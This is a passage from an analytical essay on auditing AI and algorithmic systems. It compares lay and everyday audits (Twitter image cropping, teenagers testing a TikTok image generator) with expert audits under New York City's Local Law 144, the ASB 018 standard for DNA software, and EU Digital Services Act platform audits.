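4. Anyone affected can challenge the method or bring new evidence, and the public body decides whether the employer may continue to use the tool.

Brundage and colleagues already propose parts of this process, including registering the questions in advance and letting conclusions lapse. But they give only the company a formal chance to respond to the draft, whereas this process would give affected people one too. For COMPAS, the public body would have had to choose between predictive parity and error rate balance before anyone calculated the results, or explain why it wanted both figures. ProPublica and Northpointe might still have disagreed, but they would have been arguing about that choice rather than whose statistics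 were correct.

Opening an audit to public argument would make it slower and less final for people who want an expert verdict. A buyer hoping for a single pass or fail would get several findings, some of them disputed. Companies would lose some confidentiality because the auditor would have to disclose the claims, though it could keep the test questions secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass. For a test of whether a model helps people make weapons, even the detailed claims might be too dangerous to publish. The public could then debate how much risk to accept, but would have to leave most of the testing to people with security clearance.

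People who want an open argument would have to let some facts stay settled. Latour raised this worry in 2004, after reading an American political strategist's advice to keep stressing scientific uncertainty about global warming because the debate was close to being settled against his side. A vendor can likewise keep an unwelcome audit in dispute by commissioning one rebuttal after another. The public body would therefore need a rule that a finding is reopened only for new evidence or a change to the system, not for a repeated objection. The rule would also bind critics when a finding went against them. People who oppose the whole system would face a harder choice, because taking part might help to legitimise it.

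The process would meet only some of the AI Now Institute's objections. The public body could pay affected people for their time, and the auditor could do the testing that they cannot, although there is separate evidence on how much people without technical credentials can find for themselves. But if the public body has no real power to refuse the tool at the first step, the later steps are only consultation, and people who want the tool gone would do better to campaign for a law against it.

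## Can people without technical credentials audit AI?

Someone rejected by a tool that ranks job applicants may know nothing about statistics or machine learning, but a lot about looking for work. Two separate arguments support letting such people audit AI. The first is that they notice faults that experts miss, which needs evidence. The second is that people have a right to a say in systems that affect them, which would hold even if they never found a fault.

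### Sheep on the fells

The best-known case of experts ignoring useful lay knowledge involves sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the Cumbrian hills. Scientists said this would have no effect. Six weeks later the government banned the sale of sheep from the area. It said the ban would last three weeks, but then extended it indefinitely. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on interviews with the hill farmers to describe what happened next.

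The scientists had based their forecasts on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants take up little of it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, so plants kept absorbing the caesium and sheep kept eating the plants. The scientists also tested whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, by fencing sheep into plots treated with different amounts of the mineral. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hillsides would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, then quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

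Nisbet reports in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that restrictions on sheep from affected British uplands lasted 26 years. Over that time, farmers, local officials and independent scientists gradually learned to work together. They needed each other because the farmers understood hill sheep and the scientists understood the soil chemistry that kept the caesium in the grass.

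### Experts without certificates

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, use the Cumbrian case to ask how far participation in technical decisions should extend. They accept that certified scientists should not decide alone, but think their fellow sociologists had blurred the line between experts and everyone else so thoroughly that those sociologists could no longer say where participation should stop.

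Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. The farmers were experts who had learned from experience and had no certificate. Collins and Evans distinguish two levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to add to a field, as the farmers did on the ecology of hill sheep. People with interactional expertise know enough to hold an informed conversation with its practitioners, but not to do the work themselves.

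Only one side needs interactional expertise in the other's field for the two to combine their knowledge. The Cumbrian farmers did not have to learn radiation science if the scientists were willing to learn about sheep. Collins and Evans suggest that when scientists are unwilling, the other side needs a go-between, such as a scientist from an environmental group. American AIDS activists, whose campaign the sociologist Steven Epstein made famous, took on this role themselves. They found that they had to learn the language of science to represent patients' interests in clinical trials.

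Collins and Evans argue that people can take part as experts only where they have specialist experience. Everyone else, including scientists outside their own specialism, takes part by political right, as a citizen or as someone with a stake in the outcome. On this view, a recruiter who has used the ranking tool for three years is an expert on how recruiters use it, while a machine-learning engineer who has never hired anyone is not. A rejected applicant has a stake in the tool and may also have expertise, but being rejected does not by itself make someone an expert.

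This distinction is useful for AI audits, but it assumes that someone can tell which parts of a dispute are technical. In the COMPAS case, the choice between predictive parity and error rate balance looked technical but turned out to be largely political. Collins and Evans also admit that they have almost nothing to say about which fields of experience should count.

### Auditing by using

Website users were already auditing algorithms when Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named the practice "everyday algorithm auditing". People come across harmful behaviour while using a system, tell others, and work out together what is going on. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* describes 15 cases.

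In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a screenshot of himself beside a colleague with darker skin. Twitter's software, which automatically cropped large pictures for previews, showed only the lighter-skinned man. He swapped their positions and got the same result. Other users joined in, and one put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the software might be responding to McConnell's red tie, so users swapped the ties, and McConnell still appeared. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

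Users can catch problems in AI systems because they encounter situations that the developers did not think of. Shen and colleagues cite a team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from software that captions images. The team learned only after releasing the software that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

The 15 cases don't show how often users are right. Shen and colleagues started with prominent cases they already knew and searched the news and social media for more, so they would have missed most false alarms that nobody shared.

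### One example or ten thousand

Some claims about a system can be proved with one good example. Guests on the hotel site Booking.com gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category, and the site calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. This showed that the lowest possible score was 2.5, rather than the zero or one that guests had expected. Booking.com later changed the scale.

A claim that software tends to favour one group is different because it concerns a rate. Repeated tests on McConnell and Obama reveal little about other faces, so a Twitter user ran a larger experiment with 92 pairs of faces. But 92 pairs are too few to detect a modest bias, because the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 10 percentage points either way.

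Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) then ran the test at scale in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They paired photographs of celebrities at random, with 10,000 pairs for each combination of groups, which cut the margin of error to about one percentage point. The software favoured white people over Black people, as users had said, but it favoured women over men more strongly. It chose a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time. The preference for white people may have come partly from the dark backgrounds in most of the photographs. In the user's experiment, which had plain white backgrounds, the software had favoured Black faces.

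Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures to women's bodies instead of their heads. In what they call a preliminary analysis, Yee and colleagues examined 100 photographs of men and 100 of women. The crop missed the head in at most three of each, usually because it had centred on something like the number on a sports shirt. They were testing their own employer's product, but they published their code and recommended removing this kind of automatic cropping. Users had also objected that they had no control over how their pictures appeared, and Yee and colleagues accept that no fairness statistic could resolve that objection.

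Larger samples don't help if people can't get the evidence. Starting in 2011, small business owners suspected that the review site Yelp was hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They compared their experiences on Yelp's forum, and the dispute led to hundreds of lawsuits, all unsuccessful. To show a pattern, someone would have had to compare how Yelp filtered reviews for advertisers and non-advertisers while accounting for fake reviews, and Yelp held most of the data. The owners never proved the bias and could not have ruled it out.

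A rejected job applicant is in an even weaker position than the Yelp owners, because an applicant sees only one decision about one person. Twitter users could upload another picture and see the result within seconds. The closest of the 15 cases involves an entrepreneur who could compare his Apple Card credit limit with his wife's only because they were married. He noticed that his limit was 20 times hers, though she had the better credit score.

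People outside a system can sometimes learn more about it with professional help or a court order. *The Fall of an Algorithm (2024)* lists VioGén, a Spanish government tool that estimates the risk of further violence against victims of domestic abuse. After the interior ministry declined requests for an audit, the Eticas Foundation worked with victims and published an external one. The tool had underestimated the risk in some cases. In Idaho, a lawsuit forced the state to publish the algorithm it used to set care budgets for people with disabilities, and the court found the algorithm arbitrary and unconstitutional.

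### Thirteen public systems on paper

Everyday auditors are self-selected, whereas *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) recruited members of the public through Prolific, an online research platform, and asked them to assess AI systems that governments might use. Of the 130 people who responded, 65% were women, 57% were under 35 and about half had at least 16 years of education. The main statistical analysis covers 107 of them.

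The participants watched a three-minute video about bias in AI, and anyone who then failed a two-question test had to leave. Next they saw a worked example in which Eric, a fictional social worker, audited a hiring tool. Each participant then assessed up to three of 13 systems, such as one that allocates housing and one that looks for fraud in immigration applications. They rated how risky a mistake would be, named the groups it might harm, and chose which group the designers should prioritise.

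They had only short descriptions of these systems and could not test them, so the exercise was closer to an impact assessment than an audit. It shows how people reason about who might get hurt, but not whether they could detect harm from a working system.

Participants rated some systems as riskier than others, giving immigration fraud detection an average risk of 4.34 on a five-point scale and renewable energy management 3.13. Their ratings also rose with the severity the researchers had assigned to each system, but only by 0.14 points per step, or about half a point between the least and most severe.

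The largest disagreement was over software that assesses teaching materials across schools. The researchers gave it the lowest severity, 1, because they thought it unlikely to cause direct harm. Participants rated it 4.00, higher than they rated housing allocation, which the researchers had scored 5. Jackson and colleagues call their scores "expert-coded", but they assigned them without consulting outside specialists in education or housing. The participants may have misjudged the software, or they may have been thinking about what happens when one program influences what every school teaches.

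When asked who might be harmed, participants named at least one of the groups on the researchers' list 81.5% of the time, but on average they named only 51.6% of the listed groups. They usually noticed risks to people of a particular race or national origin, but named age 43% of the time when it was listed, and parental status only 29%. How often participants named at least one group depended on the length of the list. All of them did so for housing, which had four listed groups, compared with 29.6% for teaching materials, which had one.

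Some of the respondents' principles conflicted. Ninety per cent agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, yet 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those needs. If the same people responded to both statements, at least 39% agreed with both. The second statement may have confused them.

Jackson and colleagues found no clear link between risk ratings and gender, age, income or minority status, so they suggest that public audits should concentrate on good discussion rather than on recruiting a demographic cross-section. This seems premature, because a study of 107 people could easily miss moderate differences, and two people who rate a system as equally risky may still notice different faults in it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that Eric, who cares about poverty and housing, may have steered participants towards concerns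 about equality, and that the participants were stand-ins for the people such systems affect.

### Fourteen teenagers and 1,200 pictures

Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning AI Auditing*, had 14 lay auditors aged 14 and 15 test the image generator behind filters on TikTok. The generator redraws the person in a photograph to match a prompt, such as "a happy carpenter". The teenagers chose 25 occupations and tried four prompts for each on 12 photographs, making 1,200 tests. They then analysed the results for 13 of the occupations in small groups. To check the teenagers' findings, the researchers, who had experience of expert audits, later analysed all 1,200 results.

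| Finding | Teenagers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Rappers who looked masculine | 96% | 96% |
| Rappers with facial hair | 95% | 100% |
| Carpenters who looked like men | 91.7% | 94% |
| Fast-food workers who looked feminine | 80% | 75% |
| Priests who looked like men | 100% | 83% |

Apart from the priests, the figures are close. The teenagers also noticed that the generator changed people's apparent age, making presidents and senators older and science students younger. The original hypothesis had not covered this, nor, as far as the researchers know, had any earlier audit of bias in images. Five of the six groups reported on age. The researchers then found changes in apparent age in 46.75% of the pictures and changes in apparent race in 13%.

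The teenagers focused less on race. Only two groups mentioned it, although the generator had changed the apparent race of 60% of the people it redrew as rappers. One of the two noticed that the rappers' skin had become darker.

The experts' figures are also imperfect. On their first attempt, the three researchers who labelled the pictures agreed about changes in skin tone only 50.42% of the time, so they replaced that category with a simpler one. One of the teenagers, Ziyi, had anticipated this kind of problem when she argued that "older" was too vague and suggested counting wrinkles and grey hair. The researchers measured age by the same two features.

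The teenagers had a good deal of help. In the first week, when they audited each other's filters in pairs, they averaged about 30 tests, too few to support firm conclusions. The 1,200 tests came after the researchers moved everyone to one shared audit and built a spreadsheet for it. The agreement in the table shows that teenagers can collect and count evidence well when given a sound design, but it doesn't show that they would have produced the design alone.

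### Who does the work, and who gets heard

AI Now's point about burdens applies to several of these cases. The Yelp owners investigated because their livelihoods were at stake, and Morales-Navarro and colleagues describe running so many tests as tedious and time-consuming. Paying people would help, as Twitter did in 2021 when it offered the public a "bias bounty" for finding bias in its cropping software. But a company that runs a bounty also chooses which product people examine.

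Lay auditors may also do good work that nobody acts on, as the Cumbrian farmers did when they warned about the fences. Publicity can make up for a lack of formal power, but not reliably. Twitter users complained about the cropping of women's heads in January 2019, more than a year before the complaints about race. Few people joined in and little happened, though the people who raised the two issues had similar numbers of followers. Shen and colleagues could not explain the difference. A regulator that relied on everyday audits would hear mostly about the faults that happened to spread.

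Studies of lay auditing also draw their participants from a narrow group. The 71 auditors in *Who Does What in AI Auditing? (2026)* all came from one university course, and 46 of them were studying computer science, AI, or software and systems engineering. *WeAudit (2025)* tested its auditing tool with 45 students at an American university. We can learn little from such groups about how well a retired cleaner or a recent immigrant would do. Morales-Navarro and colleagues did better on racial representation, since all but one of their participants identified as African American, Asian American or multiracial, but they recruited from an after-school science programme.

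Experts also keep much of the control in these studies. A researcher proposed the hypothesis that the teenagers tested, and researchers assembled the photographs and wrote the published account. But the hypothesis built on an observation by two of the teenagers, and the groups studied age without being asked. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' study had less freedom. They could say what a system had overlooked, but the researchers chose the systems, wrote the descriptions and decided which groups counted as correct answers.

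### Advising, co-designing and deciding

"Participation" can give people very different amounts of power. In *Youth as Advisors in Participatory Design* (Noh, Fields and colleagues, 2025), three teenagers spent two hours advising teachers and researchers who were designing lessons on algorithm auditing. Advisers can improve a project with little effort, but the people in charge can ignore them. An employer that surveys rejected applicants about the ranking tool is asking for advice, even if it calls the survey a community audit.

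People who co-design an audit help to choose what it tests and how to interpret the results, as the TikTok teenagers did. Their knowledge is therefore much more likely to affect the findings. Job applicants might, for example, suggest testing CVs with a two-year gap for childcare, which a statistician could easily overlook. But the employer can still accept the findings without changing how it hires.

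In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese use a definition of public participation that includes decision-making power. By that standard, applicants or their representatives would need a vote on whether the employer may use the tool. None of the studies above gave lay auditors such a vote. The Twitter users had complete control over their own audit but none over the software.

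Collins and Evans' distinction between expertise and political rights suggests how to divide this power. Applicants have a strong claim to a vote on whether to use the tool at all and on which mistakes matter most, but a much weaker claim to decide whether 92 tests are enough. A statistician should have the last word on that question, provided that applicants have helped to choose what the tests cover.

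Applicants with a vote would also need support to use it well. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving lay auditors a checklist of groups that a system might affect, which could help people who would otherwise consider race but overlook age. Applicants might also need a go-between, like the one Collins and Evans recommend for the farmers, to question the vendor's engineers on their behalf. They would have good reason to want a different go-between if the vendor chose and paid that person.

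## Do expert audits find what they are meant to find?

An audit can miss a fault because the auditor lacks skill, the rules prescribe a poor test, the auditee withholds data or nobody enforces the duty to publish. One way to tell whether skill was the cause is to imagine a flawless auditor doing the same audit under the same conditions. If the flawless auditor would have found the fault, the real one lacked expertise, but if both would have signed the same report, better training won't help.

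Three kinds of expert audit have produced enough public reports to check whether they find what they are meant to find: bias audits of hiring tools in New York City, laboratories' audits of DNA software, and audits of large online platforms in the EU. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the survey of the auditing field, is less useful here because it dates from 2022, before the mandatory audits in New York and the EU began. It describes who was auditing but not how well the new audits worked.

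### How pooling can hide bias

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use these tools must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools.

The auditor reports an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two:

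impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Local Law 144 does not require a minimum ratio, such as the 0.80 in the American selection guidelines. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though this may break other laws.

Suppose two employers use the same tool for different jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
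|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 1.00 |

Women do badly at employer A and men at employer B, but when the two employers' data are pooled, both sexes have a selection rate of 35% and the ratio is 1.00.

The rules for Local Law 144 audits let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and from different types of job. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that an employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own data. Its share can still be tiny. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) suggests the share could even be zero. The researchers collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports, and often could not tell how much of an employer's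 own data a report contained. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some of the same results.

A flawless auditor who pooled the two employers' records would also report 1.00. A careful auditor might show the employers separately, but the rules don't require it.

For tools that score applicants, the rules also require the auditor to count how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. If the recruiter then interviews only the top 20, and those are 15 men and five women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33, but the audit does not show this.

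Missing data causes a different problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several they lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. If *x* applicants are missing this information, and a group has *n* known applicants of whom *s* were successful, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between:

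*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit applies if all the missing applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit applies if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 known men and 40 of 100 known women, a ratio of 0.80, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The selection rate for women could be anything from 27% to 60%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the women's ratio could be as low as 0.53, or the tool could have favoured women.

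On these assumptions, 70% of the published ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that the assumptions are extreme. When they supposed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as those who answered, the figure fell to 28%. No auditor can recover answers that applicants never gave, so the missing data are a problem of access. But a good auditor would have published the range of possible ratios as well as the single figure.

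### Random scores and impossible ratios

Auditors themselves caused other faults in the New York audits. When an employer has too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, as happened in 16% of the reports. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had used a random-number function to generate scores for imaginary applicants. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

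An impact ratio cannot be higher than 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when looking for the highest rate. The rules are partly to blame. They let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and an auditor might reasonably wonder whether such a group's rate can still count as the highest. Still, experts applied a one-line formula inconsistently. In some tables, the selection rate did not even equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants.

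One auditor announced that tools had "passed", including some for which the vast majority of applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool failed.

A flawless auditor would have avoided all of these problems. It is hard to say how much they distorted the overall results, because three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and a ratio of 1.05 may not mislead anyone.

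### Where the bad results went

Wright and colleagues looked for the audits as a job applicant would. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants about a tool.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software, and only one may have to audit it. Each employer judges whether its own use is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call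 this "null compliance".

Some evidence suggests that employers withhold unfavorable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80, but people who work in auditing told Groves and colleagues, in a 2024 companion study, that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several of them had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.80 in two categories, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

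The auditors in these cases may have done excellent work. An employer with a bad result has good reason to keep it private, because a regulator or a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination case. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation of Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost much more.

The tools look worse in the larger collection, where Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of audits. The two findings are compatible because an audit reports many ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, so the law was right to require those. None came from comparing men with women overall.

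Someone still has to review the audits after they are published. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025, and called that enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

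Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and benefits from stricter enforcement. But their account and the law firm's agree on the main findings. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. City officials had largely not used their investigation workbook or the technical specialists available in another department. This was partly a failure of expertise after all, on the part of the officials checking the audits.

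The 32 companies had all published an audit, so they were probably among the more careful ones, and the comparison does not cover employers that published none. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had the power to investigate without a complaint but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave it no such power. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to look for violations that no one had complained about or to investigate fully those the Comptroller had identified.

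Local Law 144 may still have done some good. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and others may have examined their tools for the first time. Whether this reduced discrimination is unknown, because the people who replace a tool may be more biased than the tool was.

### Meeting the standard for DNA software

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard for software that American forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA from crime scenes. These samples often contain DNA from several people. The software compares the probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed to the sample with their probability if the suspect did not. The ratio of the two, called a likelihood ratio, can be presented to a jury. STRmix, one of the two leading programs, has been used in more than 690,000 cases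 worldwide, according to its makers.

A laboratory has to validate the software on samples from known contributors before using it. Jin and colleagues treat this validation as an audit. In 2020, the American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board published a standard for it, ASB 018. One judge counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence. Other courts have excluded results because the sample was outside the range the laboratory had validated, for example because it contained DNA from too many people.

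Jin and colleagues found five audit reports on STRmix in the public repository, from four laboratories. They interpreted each requirement of the standard as generously as they could, and on that reading all five audits complied. They then compared the audits with what the standard was meant to achieve:

| What the standard is meant to achieve | What auditors did | Wording that allowed it |
|---|---|---|
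| Test the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two audits gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst has to estimate in real cases | Auditors must evaluate the analyst's inputs, but not their effect on accuracy |
| Judge results against limits set in advance | One reported false negative rates of up to 16% and called the performance "as expected", without having said what it expected | Auditors must "address" accuracy |
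| Test enough samples | One tested the consistency of repeated runs on a single four-person sample, another on eight samples | Auditors must do "sufficient" studies |
| Say which samples the software should not be used on | None did | The standard mentions "limitations" but does not define them or require a list |

The analyst's estimate of the number of contributors strongly affects the software's results. In one of the New York City laboratory's audits, analysts underestimated this number in 25 of 40 samples containing DNA from five people, and the software then excluded some true contributors. An audit that supplies the right number can't detect this problem, because it tests the software but not the analyst.

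When the STRmix software wrongly linked someone to a sample, an auditor wrote that this was "not a failure of STRmix". Auditors also asserted that a trained analyst would notice such errors, but did not test this.

A flawless auditor could have done much better under this standard, because it allows thorough work, and two of the laboratories did use their analysts' estimates. The auditors were DNA experts working on a system that their own laboratory wanted to use, and in at least one case the software's developer seems to have done part of the work. The standard failed because it let them stop early. Three of the five audits were finished before it existed, so it apparently required little that laboratories weren't already doing.

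The study has limits. Only one of the five reports, from the Maryland State Police, includes a claim of compliance with ASB 018, and an official assessor might read the requirements more strictly than Jin and colleagues did. Two of the researchers regularly testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. About 90 American laboratories use STRmix, so five reports can't represent them all. A weak audit also doesn't show that the software gave a wrong answer in any particular case.

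### Four platforms with the same duties

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, read four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. Solarova and colleagues compared how the auditors checked three duties:

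| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Said they had validated how the platform identifies minors, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Did not examine how the platform determines age, because of a European Commission investigation |
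| Target no adverts using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested whether the platform blocked adverts with forbidden keywords |

Checking that a setting exists is much easier than checking that it works. A teenager who has claimed to be 25 passes a check that relies on stated age. An advertiser who can't select "diabetes" might reach many of the same people by selecting an interest in sugar-free recipes, and neither a list of permitted categories nor a keyword filter would stop that.

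The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure once. These methods suit a ledger, which changes only when somebody edits it. A recommendation system keeps learning from its users, so a setting that worked on the day of the inspection may have little effect a month later. Auditors can also go wrong by relying on a platform's own explanations. In earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment.

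KPMG's auditors were the most open about what they could not establish, and they gave TikTok negative conclusions on those points. The other platforms' auditors faced similar difficulties but gave positive conclusions. This could lead platforms to prefer auditors who are less open about such limits.

The rules are part of the problem, because they require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but set no threshold for any of these, and they do not define "reasonable certainty" about a user's age. Yet EY's team compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings, so the rules would have allowed its colleagues to do the same on Facebook. However, Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. Later rounds of audits may also have improved.

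One proposal is to add tests with simulated users, which would check how the platform behaves rather than how its documents describe it. To check the duty towards minors, an auditor would create accounts for teenagers aged 14 to 17 and adults aged 18 to 25 with the same interests. Each simulated user would spend up to an hour a day on the platform for 20 days, and the auditor would count the adverts that matched their interests.

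Their rule for interpreting the result needs work, though. They would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the teenagers saw significantly fewer matching adverts. With few accounts, an auditor might find no significant difference on a platform that obeys the law and wrongly conclude that it profiles minors. And a platform that halved the number of profiled adverts it showed to teenagers could pass, although the law prohibits all of them. The auditor would have to decide in advance how large a difference counts and use enough accounts to detect it. An advert can also match a teenager's interests without profiling, for example because it appears beside a gaming video. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users behave less naturally than real ones and that other researchers often cannot replicate such audits.

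### Would a second auditor agree?

If expert judgement is reliable, two competent auditors who examine the same system should usually reach the same verdict. None of these studies tested this, and they offer only indirect evidence.

The platform audits come closest to a fair comparison of auditors, because the auditors checked identical duties. But they checked them on different platforms, so different verdicts may reflect real differences between the platforms. EY's audits are more revealing, because its teams compared outputs on YouTube but looked for a menu on Facebook. This suggests that the method depends on the team or the client as well as the firm. The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical in method and conclusions, although people use the two platforms differently.

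New York's yearly audits could have provided a natural test of whether auditors agree if employers had changed auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 reports from 2023 that were followed by another in 2024, and almost all the employers had kept the same auditor. The two reviews of the 32 companies are the clearest case of different people judging the same material. One review found one problem and the other found 17, which is very poor agreement, but the reviewers were checking published audits rather than the tools, and the city's officials had skipped most of their procedure.

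A proper test of expert audits would be simple to design. A regulator could give two auditors the same tool, records and question, without letting them confer, and publish both reports. If the auditors disagreed, the regulator could check whether they had used different data, definitions or thresholds. Agreement would be reassuring only if the question was a good one, since all auditors who pooled the records of employers A and B would agree on 1.00.

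### Which audits changed something

An audit can find a fault without getting anyone to fix it. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of change after many kinds of audit. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined the work of selected journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms, consultancies and companies.

Journalists had the most visible effects. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, a technology news outlet, led to lawsuits, new regulation and changes at large companies. In one settlement, the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a tool that selected audiences for housing adverts. Campaigners and lawyers acting for affected people also got results. Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, helped to end the use of an algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades and another that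 the Home Office used to sort visa applications.

The effects of academic audits were usually unclear, with exceptions such as Gender Shades. Researchers mostly measured a system's performance and published the result. When they studied products, models and algorithms, only 14% of their abstracts mentioned accountability. Birhane and colleagues found that audits tended to achieve more when the auditor named a specific system and made a specific demand. The timing of the audit and whether the auditor worked under contract mattered less.

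The study could not establish a success rate for each kind of auditor. It selected two prominent news outlets, whose failures are less famous than their successes, and counted even media coverage as an effect. Consultants' clients may have fixed faults in private. The study covers a period before most of the audits now required by law, so it can't show whether a legal duty makes companies act on what auditors find.

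An influential audit is not necessarily accurate. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS changed the field despite an error in its dataset, though its main complaint held up after the error was corrected. When a company changes something after an audit, the auditor may not be the cause. HireVue kept its facial analysis out of its auditor's reach and later announced that it would stop using it. Birhane and colleagues point out that it did so only after a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

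## Why do experts keep their authority over AI audits?

Governments keep giving expert auditors more work, even though critics have argued for years that no expert can understand a whole AI system, and the audits in New York and the EU have provided plenty of new evidence for that view. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Britain's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies, employs about 12,500 people and contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. California is setting up a register of auditors.

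Experts might keep their authority because audits reassure people, because several professions want the work, because laws require somebody to sign off on audits, or because experts know more than the people who rely on them. Critics may also help preserve that authority by asking for more kinds of expert. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different outcomes after a long run of poor audits. Authority based on knowledge should shrink, whereas authority based on reassurance or a legal duty could survive.

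### Comfort and the auditable organisation

Michael Power, who thought audits mainly produce comfort, also tried to explain how they spread. *Annexing New Audit Spaces*, a study of accountants' attempts to move into new fields, reports that Power deliberately left "audit" undefined. He thought the word's vagueness let people apply it to pollution, public spending and technology as well as company accounts.

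Power argues that organisations then change to suit the auditor. An auditor can't watch everything an organisation does, so they check its internal controls, the procedures and records it uses to check itself. To pass, the organisation writes more procedures, keeps more records and appoints someone to look after them. This makes the next audit easier and reassures everyone, whether or not the organisation's work has improved. Financial auditing has moved in this direction over the past 400 years. Auditors used to look mainly for fraud, but they now judge whether accounts give a "true and fair" picture, and they rely more on internal controls and less on detailed testing.

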